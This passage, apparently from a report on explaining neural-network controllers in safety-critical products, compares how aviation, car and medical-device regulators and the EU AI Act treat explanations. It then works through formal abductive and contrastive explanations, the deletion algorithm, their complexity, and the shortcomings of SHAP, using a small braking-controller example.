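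The comparison with usual care also cannot show whether the network faithfully copied the original algorithm, because the participants' usual treatment was a set of commercial systems. In a direct comparison with that algorithm, 99% of the small automatic doses nearly matched. None deviated when blood sugar was below 70 mg/dL, according to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, which is reassuring because extra insulin is most dangerous then. If the controller doses every five minutes, however, the other 1% amounts to about three doses a day, and an engineer would want to know what the situations that led to them have in common.

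The original algorithm can help explain the network. Suppose a wearer's blood sugar falls too low at 3 a.m., after several doses. An engineer can run the original algorithm on the recorded data and see the forecast behind each dose it calculates. If the network gave the same doses, the forecast reasonably explains why they were appropriate, though the network may have computed them differently. If the network gave more insulin, the forecast explains only the doses it should have given.

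Wearers of conventional insulin delivery systems don't get such an account either. *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity* describes the three main types of commercial algorithm and notes that their details remain proprietary. But the manufacturer of a conventional system, unlike that of a neural controller, can inspect its algorithm's logic when something goes wrong.

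Boris Kovatchev, who directs the university's diabetes technology centre, sees another advantage in networks because they could learn from the person wearing them. The original algorithm would then lose much of its value as a reference, because where a network meant to improve on it behaves differently, the difference could be either a fault or a useful adaptation. The FDA encourages manufacturers of continuously updating models to discuss them early, and refers them to its guidance on change control plans.

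A 40-person home trial of AIDANET was recruiting in April 2026, according to Decentrialz's *A Randomized Parallel Clinical Trial of AIDANET, an Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm*. It compares using AIDANET with and without the wearer's help at mealtimes, so it should provide more evidence about safety at home but little about how the network chooses its doses.

### Can clinical evidence replace an explanation?

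Regulators approve many drugs whose mechanisms are unknown. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, and researchers still disagree about how metformin, a common diabetes drug, lowers blood sugar. Trials showed that these drugs help more than they harm. Some argue that the same kind of evidence should be enough to approve a neural network that decides how much of a well-understood hormone to give. Requiring an explanation could also keep a better treatment from patients, or lead manufacturers to choose a simpler controller that works less well.

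The argument is strong when the question is whether a device benefits patients on average, because an explanation cannot answer that. A controller whose doses are fully explained could still be worse than the existing treatment, just as many drugs with a convincing mechanism have failed in trials.

The usual reply is that devices are used in conditions that no trial covered. The FDA's draft guidance gives drift in a model's inputs as one example, and warns that users may not notice it. Such drift could occur if a new glucose sensor responded slightly faster than the old one. A network can also learn a shortcut that works throughout the trial. If it learned to expect meals at certain times of day, its doses would be right in a hotel trial where everyone eats at normal hours, but it might give a night-shift worker insulin for lunch while they were asleep.

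A neural controller computes a new output every few minutes from a combination of inputs that may never have occurred before, and that output can change sharply between two similar situations. The dose of a drug is usually fixed or changed by a doctor. The difference is one of degree, because drugs are also used in new conditions, including in patients whose illnesses would have excluded them from the trials.

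Dose limits, alarms and monitoring after approval also help deal with this, and simulation can cover many more cases than a trial. The university's simulator, developed with the University of Padova, originally had 300 virtual patients, divided equally between adults, adolescents and children. The FDA accepted it as a substitute for preclinical trials of closed-loop insulin pumps, according to *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials*. Engineers could use it to move the virtual patients' meals to the middle of the night, but they would have to think of doing so. An explanation showing that doses depended heavily on the time of day would give them the idea.

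The comparison with drugs is also weak because a network is much easier to study. An engineer can run a frozen network a million times in an afternoon, changing one thing at a time, but researchers cannot test a drug on the same patient that way. It may be impossible to know how a drug works when it is approved, but if nobody knows how a small insulin controller works, that may only be because nobody has studied it.

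US rules require prescribing information to state when a drug's mechanism of action is unknown. In its draft guidance, the FDA asks device manufacturers to list known limitations, but a manufacturer could follow the guidance without telling wearers that nobody can explain why the network set a particular dose.

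## How do the three sets of demands compare, and does the EU AI Act align them?

Regulators of aircraft, cars and medical devices all want manufacturers to explain how they designed a neural controller, but they agree on little else. In the table, "empty" marks a question that a sector's main rules and guidance leave unanswered.

| Question | Aviation | Cars | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is owed an explanation? | EASA: engineers, certifiers, investigators and users. FAA: mainly the certifier | The authority, while the driver gets status messages and a manual | Reviewers and users |
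| Of what? | EASA: the model's behaviour and each output relevant to the user's task. FAA: the design and its limits | The design, the safety concept and the effect of each input | How the manufacturer built and tested the network, and its limitations. Empty for individual doses |
| When? | Before approval, in use if time allows, and after an accident | Before sale in Europe, and after a suspected defect in the US | Before authorisation, and in the instructions for use |
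| With what legal force? | Guidance, which can become binding in a particular project | Law in Europe. Empty in the US until NHTSA investigates | Law on documentation and instructions, guidance on most matters specific to AI |
| How does anyone test its validity? | Empty: EASA expects validity but suggests no way to show it | Empty: authorities test the car's behaviour, not the truth of a stated reason | Nearly empty: the FDA's draft recommends testing but doesn't specify the test |
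| What evidence may replace it? | EASA: further mitigation, with no stated amount. FAA: measured performance | Empty in the current rules, except through exemptions. A safety case under the draft UN regulation | Clinical evidence, plus limits and alarms outside the network |

The validity row has the most serious gap. No authority in the three sectors has published a test that would detect when a clear, prompt explanation is false.

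Another gap is that the first row leaves out the people a controller injures. An investigator or an authority may learn why a car braked or a pump delivered too much insulin, but none of these rules entitles the injured person to the same explanation.

### Why the sectors differ

Airline pilots train on a particular type of aircraft and return to the simulator regularly, so EASA can count part of their training as explanation. Car owners may never read the manual, so car regulators accept simple dashboard messages for them and direct the detailed explanation to the authority. People who wear insulin controllers fall between these two groups, because American rules require manufacturers to train them, but they can't read explanations while they are asleep.

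The timing of explanations depends largely on whether an authority approves the product before sale. An authority that does can demand documents while the manufacturer still needs its approval, but it receives them before anyone knows which fault will matter. NHTSA, which doesn't approve cars before sale, can ask about the actual fault, but only after drivers have encountered it on the road.

The sectors also differ in how much they can learn from trials. A glucose sensor measures the effect of an insulin controller every few minutes, so even a trial with fifteen volunteers was informative. In aviation, a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and one aircraft would need more than 100,000 years to fly that long. Regulators therefore rely on arguments about the design, so losing the trace links is a bigger problem in aviation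 than in medicine. Tesla's fleet drives enough miles for its rate of major collisions to be estimated, but not enough to show how the network handles every rare situation.

Whether a person can act in time can matter more than the sector. A pilot has several minutes to consider a suggested cruising altitude, so in this respect the suggestion is more like a treatment recommendation to a doctor than like a collision advisory in the same cockpit.

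These facts don't fully explain why the demands differ. EASA and the FAA approve the same aircraft, flown by crews with similar training, but they ask for different explanations because they make rules differently.

### What the AI Act requires manufacturers to explain

The EU's AI Act may not align the three sectors, even though it covers products in all of them. It has been in force since August 2024, but its main duties start later. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* gives as one reason for the law that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision. Its examples are job applications and public benefits, where the concern is unfair treatment. Much of the law's approach to explanation makes more sense for those cases than for a pump or an autopilot.

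Article 13 requires transparency to deployers, the Act's term for people and organisations that use an AI system professionally. The provider, usually the manufacturer, must design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, so a provider whose network has no such ability could probably omit this, but it would still have to make the output interpretable in some way. Article 13 doesn't require the provider to prove that an explanation is true of the network.

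The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses a system for a personal, non-professional activity. Airlines and taxi companies are deployers, but the owner of a private car and someone who wears an insulin controller at home are not. The clinic that prescribed the controller might count as a deployer, but its staff aren't present when the pump delivers a dose.

Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, whoever has this task must be able to:

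- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly, taking into account the available interpretation tools
- disregard or override the output, or stop the system

This is the closest the Act comes to EASA's operational explainability. The proportionality qualifier is necessary because a sleeping wearer can do none of these things. A manufacturer would presumably rely on alarms and dose limits at night and offer more information during the day.

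Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a deployer's decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

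This right could have helped the injured person who is missing from the table, but it covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. Aircraft, cars and medical devices come under Annex I. Annex III also lists safety components used in managing road traffic, but Article 86 excludes that category. A few medical products, such as software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, may qualify because Annex III lists their use as well. It does not list insulin controllers.

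### Direct duties for devices, indirect ones for aircraft and cars

Annex I contains two lists of EU product laws. Under most of the laws in Section A, the manufacturer shows that a product meets general requirements, often with the help of a notified body, and then attaches the CE mark. The Medical Device Regulation is in Section A. Section B contains laws for sectors with their own approval systems, including civil aviation and motor vehicles.

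For a high-risk system in a Section A product, Articles 13 and 14 apply directly, and the notified body checks compliance as part of its ordinary assessment. A closed-loop insulin controller would count as high-risk because its device class requires assessment by a notified body.

Hardly any of the Act applies directly to Section B products. Instead, it amends the sectors' own laws to make the Commission take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes more detailed rules. Article 108 does this for aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for its rulemaking, accordingly lists responding to those requirements as its first objective. Articles 13 and 14 could influence what a pilot sees, but only after EASA and the Commission have translated them into aviation rules.

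The obligation to take requirements "into account" is weak. The Commission could conclude that EASA's objectives on explanations for users already achieve the aims of Articles 13 and 14, and change nothing. Article 86 is not among the requirements the Commission must consider, so its right to an explanation doesn't carry over.

The Act amends the EU's vehicle laws in a similar way, but many of the rules for cars come from the UN, where governments negotiate them. The Act doesn't bind those negotiations, so it can affect UN Regulation 171 only through the position the EU takes in them. It has more influence on the EU's own regulation for driverless vehicles. The Commission amended that regulation in March 2026, four months before the duty to consider the AI Act began to apply, so the next amendment should be the first the duty affects.

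### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), dated 19 November 2025, proposed delaying the high-risk rules until standards or other support tools were available. The European Parliament and the Council instead chose fixed dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The regulation leaves the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 86 unchanged but postpones Articles 13 and 14.

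| System | Listed in | Articles 13 and 14 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin controller | Annex I, Section A | Direct duties from 2 August 2028 | Does not apply |
| Collision advisory network | Annex I, Section B | No direct duties, but the Commission must consider them in new aviation rules | Does not apply |
| Driving network | Annex I, Section B | No direct duties, but the Commission must consider them in new EU vehicle rules | Does not apply |
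| Credit scoring software, for comparison | Annex III | Direct duties from 2 December 2027 | Applies |

The original dates were 2 August 2027 for Annex I products and 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the omnibus did not postpone, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so anyone who invokes Article 86 before then may have trouble showing that it covers their case.

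Some manufacturers will have even longer to comply. If a company lawfully sells one unit of an insulin controller before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The AI Act does not specify whether retraining the network counts as such a change. If it doesn't, a manufacturer could replace every weight and still have no duty to make the output interpretable.

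The omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component. It excludes systems used only for non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. This affects aviation because Article 108 concerns only safety components. A European version of the Collins network that suggests cruising altitudes would probably fall outside the definition, so demands for an explanation would come only from EASA's guidance.

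The omnibus adds the duty to consider the AI Act to seven more articles of the EU's main aviation law, including those on air operations and aerodromes, but sets no deadline for the resulting rules. It is stricter on machinery, which it moved from Section A to Section B. The Commission must write requirements for AI in machinery that "reflect" those of the Act. These must apply by 2 August 2028, so machinery may have binding transparency requirements before aircraft do.

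*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU mainly gained time. This is fair for the explanation duties, which are as vague as before. However, the omnibus gives the Commission a new power that could change those duties for medical devices. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which of the Act's requirements it will limit because laws in Section A already give equal or better protection. The Medical Device Regulation covers much of what Article 13 requires in instructions, but not the duty to make outputs interpretable, so the Commission would find it hard to justify removing that duty.

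### The unfinished revision of the device rules

Medical devices could still follow machinery into Section B. In March 2026, Parliament voted to move every law in Section A to Section B, according to *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*, a summary by the Portuguese technology institute IPN. The industry association MedTech Europe reports that the Council wanted devices to stay under both the AI Act and the device rules, and that the Council's view prevailed.

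The Commission had already proposed, on 16 December 2025, a revision of the device rules that would also amend Annex I of the AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* that the device rules would become the primary framework. In June, the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) recorded that several governments supported limiting how far the AI Act applies to devices. Some also wanted changes to the Commission's proposed powers to write AI requirements for the sector.

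Parliament's public health committee has since approved a version that largely retains the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Parliament had been aiming for a full vote in early 2027, but Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that it would vote in December. That vote would settle only Parliament's position, and Parliament would still have to agree a text with the Council. Until they agree, devices remain in Section A, with their AI Act duties due to start in August 2028.

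Manufacturers support the move because they don't want to document the same product under two laws. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), written against Parliament's earlier attempt, objects that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the meaningful obligations attached to it. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warns that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members have a commercial interest in more testing, but the objection is strong on explanations. The Medical Device Regulation does not require that anyone be able to interpret a network's output, so a move to Section B would remove the only binding interpretability requirement for an insulin controller. The EU could meet much of this objection by setting equivalent requirements and a deadline, as it did for machinery.

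The AI Act therefore gives the three European sectors some common wording but does not impose the same duties on them. It also adds nothing to the validity row of the first table, because a device maker could comply with Article 13 by supplying explanations that nobody has checked against the network.

### A shared vocabulary

These rules are hard to compare partly because regulators use the same words for different things. ISO/IEC (2025) tried to clarify the terms in TS 6254, a voluntary technical specification published in September 2025. It defines explainability as a property that lets a given human audience "comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". Transparency is a separate property, which concerns communicating appropriate information about a system, such as its limitations and data sources. Under these definitions, most of what the FDA recommends disclosing is transparency,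 and EASA's objectives on runtime monitors and flight recorders are not really about explainability.

Its most useful distinction is between a rationale and a justification. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision, while a justification gives reasons sufficient for choosing that decision, whether or not they affected it. If a car brakes because of a shadow while a cyclist happens to be ahead, "There is a cyclist ahead" would be a good justification for braking but a false rationale.

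ISO/IEC accept both justifications and rationales as explanations, and note that an explanation for an end user can favour comprehension over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. A justification may be enough for a doctor who can check a recommendation against medical knowledge, but an accident investigator or an engineer looking for unintended behaviours needs a rationale. EASA could make its validity objective much clearer by stating which of the two it means.

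The specification also defines "behavioural accuracy", which measures whether an explanation leads to the same outcomes as the system's actual decisions. A manufacturer could test this by having engineers predict the controller's outputs from its explanations. But an explanation could predict the outputs correctly without identifying their cause. If cyclists and shadows always appeared together in the test, "it brakes for cyclists" would predict every stop even if the controller was reacting to the shadows.

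It is unclear whether any regulator relies on TS 6254. Most of the texts compared here, including Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, UN Regulation 171 and the FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, predate it and so could not have cited it. Following it also gives a manufacturer no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because that presumption requires harmonised standards listed in the EU's Official Journal or common specifications from the Commission. Applicants can still use its definitions to tell an authority exactly what kind of explanation they are offering.

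## What is a formal explanation, and how is one computed?

A formal explanation comes with a proof, so it could fill the gap that regulators have left on validity. For example, the car that brakes for a shadow while a cyclist happens to be ahead might display the cyclist as the reason. One precise version of that claim is that the car would brake with the cyclist there, whatever the rest of the scene looked like. A verifier, a program that searches a whole region of inputs for a counterexample, could refute this by finding a scene with the cyclist and no shadow in which the car doesn't brake.

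Researchers first applied the definition to much simpler models than neural networks. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) looked for a minimal set of features that makes all the others irrelevant to a decision. One example is a classifier that decides on university applications from four features: work experience, whether this is a first application, the entrance exam and grades. It rejects a first-time applicant who has work experience but failed the exam and has poor grades. The exam and grades explain the rejection because, with those two fixed, no change to the other two would get the applicant in.

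*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) extended the approach to any model that engineers can write as constraints for an automated solver, and demonstrated it on neural networks. Abductive explanations are named after abduction, a form of reasoning that looks for hypotheses that would account for an observation.

### A braking controller with three inputs

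The following controller is small enough to check by hand. It has three inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1: the closeness of an obstacle (a), the speed at which the car is closing on it (b) and the temperature of the sensor (c). The controller computes a score and brakes if the score is above 0:

score = 2·ReLU(a + b − 1) + ReLU(a − 0.5) − 0.1c − 0.35

ReLU, the most common building block of modern networks, leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. With closeness 0.9, closing speed 0.8 and temperature 0.4, the score is 2 × 0.7 + 0.4 − 0.04 − 0.35 = 1.41, so the car brakes.

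To define an explanation of this decision, let v be the actual input, x any possible input, and κ the function that turns inputs into decisions. A set of features S is an abductive explanation if

for every x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v)

and no smaller set contained in S has the same property. In words, holding the features in S at their actual values guarantees the decision, and every one of them is needed for the guarantee. Other papers call such a set a prime-implicant explanation or a sufficient reason.

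A contrastive explanation answers the question "why not something else?" A set S is contrastive if

for some x: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside S, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v)

and, again, no smaller set contained in S has the property. Changing the features in S, and nothing else, can alter the decision.

There are eight ways to choose which of the three features to hold fixed. For each choice, we check whether the score can fall to 0 or below. The score never falls when a or b rises, and it falls when c rises, so the worst case sets a and b to 0 and c to 1, except for those held fixed.

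| Held | Free | Worst case (a, b, c) | Lowest score | Always brakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | none | (0.9, 0.8, 0.4) | 1.41 | Yes |
| b, c | a | (0, 0.8, 0.4) | −0.39 | No |
| a, c | b | (0.9, 0, 0.4) | 0.01 | Yes |
| a, b | c | (0.9, 0.8, 1) | 1.35 | Yes |
| c | a, b | (0, 0, 0.4) | −0.39 | No |
| b | a, c | (0, 0.8, 1) | −0.45 | No |
| a | b, c | (0.9, 0, 1) | −0.05 | No |
| none | a, b, c | (0, 0, 1) | −0.45 | No |

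The abductive explanations are {a, b} and {a, c}, the minimal held sets with a "yes". Holding all three features also guarantees braking, but the guarantee doesn't need both b and c. The contrastive explanations are {a} and {b, c}, the minimal free sets with a "no".

A driver would find {a, b} natural, since the car braked because an obstacle was close and getting closer fast. The other explanation, {a, c}, is equally valid, but it says that the car braked because an obstacle was close and the temperature sensor was at 0.4. A driver would probably think something had gone wrong, and an engineer should too. With closeness at 0.9 and closing speed at 0.1 or less, the score is 0.05 − 0.1c, so the car brakes if the sensor is below 0.5 and doesn't if it is above. Once the closing speed is above 0.125, temperature no longer affects the decision. The fault therefore occurs only in a narrow range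 of situations, and the actual one, with a closing speed of 0.8, is far outside that range. An engineer who saw only {a, b} would have no reason to look for the fault.

A contrastive explanation guarantees only that some change to the inputs it lists would alter the decision. Changing b and c together *can* stop the braking, but most changes to them don't. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines a stronger kind that gives the new values and guarantees a different decision whatever the other inputs are. In the braking controller, "if closeness had been 0, the car would not have braked" holds at any closing speed and temperature. "If closing speed had been 0 and temperature 1" works only while closeness is at most 0.95. At closeness 1, the score is 0.05 and the car still brakes.

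### Why each kind of explanation determines the other

For the braking controller, each abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. For example, {a, b} shares a with {a} and b with {b, c}. A hitting set of a collection is a set that shares at least one member with every set in the collection, and it is minimal if removing any member would make it miss one of them. The abductive explanations, {a, b} and {a, c}, are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, {a} and {b, c}, and the reverse is also true.

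Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that this always holds. Their proof builds on a theory of fault diagnosis that Raymond Reiter published in the 1980s, but the reason is simple. Fixing a set of features guarantees the decision exactly when changing the others cannot alter it. This means that the others don't contain a whole contrastive explanation, so the fixed set includes at least one feature from each. The same argument works with the roles reversed.

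Because of this duality, a feature that forms a contrastive explanation by itself must be in every abductive explanation, as closeness is here. The survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) also reports that a feature is in some abductive explanation exactly when it is in some contrastive one. Researchers call such a feature relevant. To show that sensor temperature is irrelevant to a decision, an engineer would have to rule it out of every contrastive explanation. Finding one abductive explanation without it, such as {a, b}, is not enough.

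The hitting-set duality covers only the question "why not some other output?" A pilot who receives "strong left" from the collision network may instead want to know why the advice wasn't "weak left". Ignatiev and colleagues (2020) call the answer a targeted contrastive explanation, and the same kind of algorithm can find one.

### The deletion algorithm

Checking every subset quickly becomes impossible, since 20 features have more than a million subsets. To find a single abductive explanation, however, one check per feature is enough. The procedure in Ignatiev and colleagues' 2018 paper works as follows:

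1. Hold every feature at its actual value.
2. Free one feature, in addition to any that earlier steps left free.
3. Ask a verifier whether any input that matches the held features gives a different output.
4. If there is none, leave the feature free. If there is one, hold the feature again and keep it in the explanation.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every feature has had one turn.

For the braking controller, suppose the engineer tries freeing a, then b, then c. With a free, the score can fall to −0.39, so a stays in the explanation. With b free, the lowest score is 0.01, so b stays free. With b and c both free, the score can fall to −0.05, so c also stays in the explanation. The resulting explanation is {a, c}, which took three calls to the verifier.

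The algorithm never needs to revisit a feature. If the output can change when some features are free, it can still change when more are free, so a feature found necessary early on remains necessary at the end.

But the order affects which explanation the engineer gets. If the engineer tries c first, it stays free, because the lowest score is 1.35. Freeing b as well then allows a score of −0.05, so b goes into the explanation, followed by a. The result is {a, b}, and the temperature problem stays hidden.

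This is a drawback of the usual way to choose the order. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) describes a system that measures how much the output changes when one feature changes, then tries to free the features with the least effect first. This tends to produce small explanations. In the braking controller, the output is by far the least sensitive to temperature, so this order always gives {a, b}. An engineer looking for suspicious dependences should instead try to free the suspicious features last, or compute all the explanations.

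Each failed check also produces a counterexample from the verifier. In the first run above, the input (0.9, 0, 1) shows why temperature had to stay in the explanation: an obstacle is very close, the car isn't closing on it, and with a hot sensor the car doesn't brake. Wu and colleagues collect these counterexamples, so the user gets one for each feature in the explanation.

The explanation depends on the verifier the algorithm uses. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) distinguishes sound verifiers, which never confirm a false property, from complete ones, which never return "unknown". If a verifier is sound but incomplete, the algorithm can treat "unknown" as a failed check and keep the feature. The explanation is still correct but may include unnecessary features.

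The proof also applies only to the exact network the verifier checked. If engineers rounded the constant 0.35 to 0.36 when installing the controller, the lowest score with b free would drop from 0.01 to 0, and {a, c} would no longer guarantee braking.

### How hard the computation is

Each call to the verifier can take a long time. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva turn the network into a set of linear constraints, with a yes/no variable for whether each ReLU is on or off. Once all these variables are fixed, the network is a linear function, which is easy to check. The braking controller's two ReLUs have at most four on/off patterns, but a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Solvers can usually rule out most patterns without examining them. However, the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, as Wu and colleagues note, and every known method for NP-complete problems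 takes exponential time in the worst case.

Explaining a decision with n features takes n of these calls. Wu and colleagues also explained a network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's position from 27-by-54-pixel images, which takes 1,458 calls per image.

The deletion algorithm guarantees a minimal explanation, which is not always the smallest. In the admissions example, an applicant with all four features in their favour has three abductive explanations. One consists of work experience and grades, another of work experience, a first application and the exam, and the third of a first application, the exam and grades. All three are minimal, because if any feature were dropped, the remaining features would no longer guarantee the decision. The first is the smallest, but the deletion algorithm could return any of them.

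A different algorithm, also from Ignatiev and colleagues' 2018 paper, finds the smallest explanation. It picks a small set of features and uses the verifier to check whether holding them fixed guarantees the same output. If it doesn't, every later set must include at least one of the features that changed in the counterexample. The next set is the smallest one that meets all such requirements collected so far.

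For the braking controller, the algorithm starts with no inputs held fixed. Suppose the verifier returns (0, 0.8, 0.4), in which only a has changed. The next guess is then {a}, and the verifier returns (0.9, 0, 1), in which b and c have changed. The next guess must include a and either b or c. If it is {a, b}, the verifier confirms it, and no smaller explanation exists. This run took three calls, but the number of calls can grow exponentially in the worst case. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), which studies networks that repeatedly respond to their surroundings, reports that collecting contrastive examples in this way is often more efficient than searching for the smallest explanation directly.

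Theorists have worked out how hard these tasks are for ReLU networks in the worst case:

| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether freeing given features can change the output | NP-complete |
| Finding a minimal abductive explanation | One such decision per feature |
| Finding the smallest contrastive explanation | NP-hard |
| Finding the smallest abductive explanation | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Getting within a factor of slightly less than √n of the smallest abductive explanation | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |

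Σ₂ᵖ is a class of problems believed to be even harder than NP-complete ones. Roughly speaking, they would remain hard even if every call to a verifier returned instantly. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proved the result on the smallest abductive explanation for multilayer networks, and showed that the task is easy for a single artificial neuron. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) extended the result to continuous inputs and added the result on approximation. The figure for contrastive explanations appears in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026).

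These results matter less for a controller with five inputs, which has only 32 subsets to check, than for one that takes in camera images. A certifier also may not need the smallest explanation, since a longer one is harder to read but just as true. In the braking example, only one of the two explanations reveals the fault, though both have two features.

### Letting the free features move only a little

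So far, a free feature could take any value from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues use a bounded version, in which each free feature may move by at most ε from its actual value. They also allow the output to move by up to δ. A set S is then an explanation if

for every x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, and |xᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ ε for all other i, then |f(x) − f(v)| ≤ δ

where f is the network's output. As before, the set must also be minimal.

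For a choice between braking and not braking, δ is 0. Many controllers need a larger δ because their output is continuous. Nearly any change in a glucose reading would alter an insulin dose slightly, so an exact explanation would have to include almost every input. With δ at 0.1 units, the explanation would include only the inputs that must stay fixed to keep the dose within 0.1 units of the actual one.

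When ε is 0.2, closeness in the braking example can fall to 0.7, closing speed can fall to 0.6 and temperature can rise to 0.6. The lowest score is then 2 × 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.06 − 0.35 = 0.39, so the car still brakes. The deletion algorithm frees all three features and returns an empty explanation.

An empty explanation means that the decision is locally robust, so no combination of changes within ε can alter it. This is a desirable property in a controller, but a reader who didn't know ε might conclude that the car braked for no reason. An explanation of this kind should therefore always include its ε.

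The explanation stays empty until ε reaches about 0.28. At 0.3, freeing all three features allows a score of −0.12, and there are two abductive explanations, {a} and {b}. Fixing either closeness or closing speed is enough to guarantee the decision, and temperature is in neither explanation. The bounded version is accurate about situations close to the actual one, but the fault doesn't occur there. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing ε is difficult, and suggest plotting how the explanation changes with ε.

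### SHAP scores and saliency maps

Heuristic explanations would not have revealed the temperature problem either. The simplest saliency map, for example, shows how fast the output changes as each input changes. At the actual input, the braking score changes at a rate of 3 for closeness, 2 for closing speed and −0.1 for temperature. These rates hold only very close to that input.

SHAP covers a much wider range of inputs. It adapts the Shapley value, a method from 1950s game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Let φ(S) be the average output over all inputs that match the actual one on the features in S. If the model has n features, the score of feature i is

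Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [φ(S ∪ {i}) − φ(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. In effect, SHAP reveals the actual values one by one, records how much each changes the average output, and averages the results over every possible order.

For the braking score, if all inputs are equally likely, closeness gets 0.89, closing speed 0.45 and temperature 0.01. These add up to the difference between the actual score, 1.41, and the average, 0.06. An engineer who saw temperature credited with less than 1% of the total would probably ignore it.

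SHAP can also mislead in the opposite direction. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, describe a decision tree with four features, each 0 or 1. At the input where all four are 0, the output is 0. The only abductive explanation is {2, 3, 4}, so feature 1 is irrelevant. Changing it does not change the output while the other three stay at 0. Yet feature 1 has the largest absolute SHAP score.

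For example, once SHAP has revealed features 2 and 3, four inputs are still possible. Only one of them, with feature 1 at 0 and feature 4 at 1, gives an output of 1, so the average output is 1/4. Revealing that feature 1 is 0 leaves two inputs, one of which gives 1, so the average rises to 1/2. SHAP attributes this increase to feature 1, even though feature 1 would affect the output only if feature 4 were 1, and feature 4 is 0.

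The example is one of many. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of variables, some true/false functions have an irrelevant feature that outranks a relevant one. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can score 0 while an irrelevant one gets a nonzero score. These results concern exact Shapley values, so better approximations in the SHAP software wouldn't fix the problem. They don't establish how often it arises in trained networks, and there is some evidence of agreement between the methods. When Ignatiev and colleagues compared them on 100 images in 2020, about 40% of the pixels SHAP ranked highest also appeared in small contrastive explanations, far more than chance would produce.

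Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, reject the defence that SHAP measures a different kind of importance and so isn't wrong just because it disagrees with abductive explanations. They prove that changing the output by altering as few features as possible never requires altering an irrelevant one, and argue that a feature that matters neither for keeping the output nor for changing it should get no credit.

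The defence is reasonable if the score is meant to show what generally influences a model. Feature 1 affects the decision tree's output at other inputs, and a developer may want to know that. The defence is much weaker if the score is meant to explain one particular output to an investigator, because feature 1 could have had either value without changing that output.

Engineers can combine the two approaches, because a verifier can check a heuristic explanation in a single call. If SHAP ranks closeness far above the other features, an engineer can use the verifier to check whether closeness alone guarantees braking. It doesn't, and the verifier would return the counterexample (0.9, 0, 1), which reveals the temperature problem. Engineers could run the same check on explanations from the network that Bassan, Eliav and Gur trained to output its own explanations. Their training encourages the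 network to name sufficient features, but doesn't prove that the features it names are sufficient.

### Inputs that could never occur

The main objection to formal explanations is that their guarantee is too broad, because an abductive explanation must hold for every combination of values of the free features, including combinations that could never occur. For a driving network, most combinations of pixel values look like random noise. The network's output on such images reveals little about how it handles roads, but if the output changes on even one of them, the explanation must include another pixel. Wu and colleagues make this criticism of earlier formal methods, and Bassan, Eliav and Gur point out that mixing real and substituted values can mislead any method that tests explanations this way, including heuristic ones.

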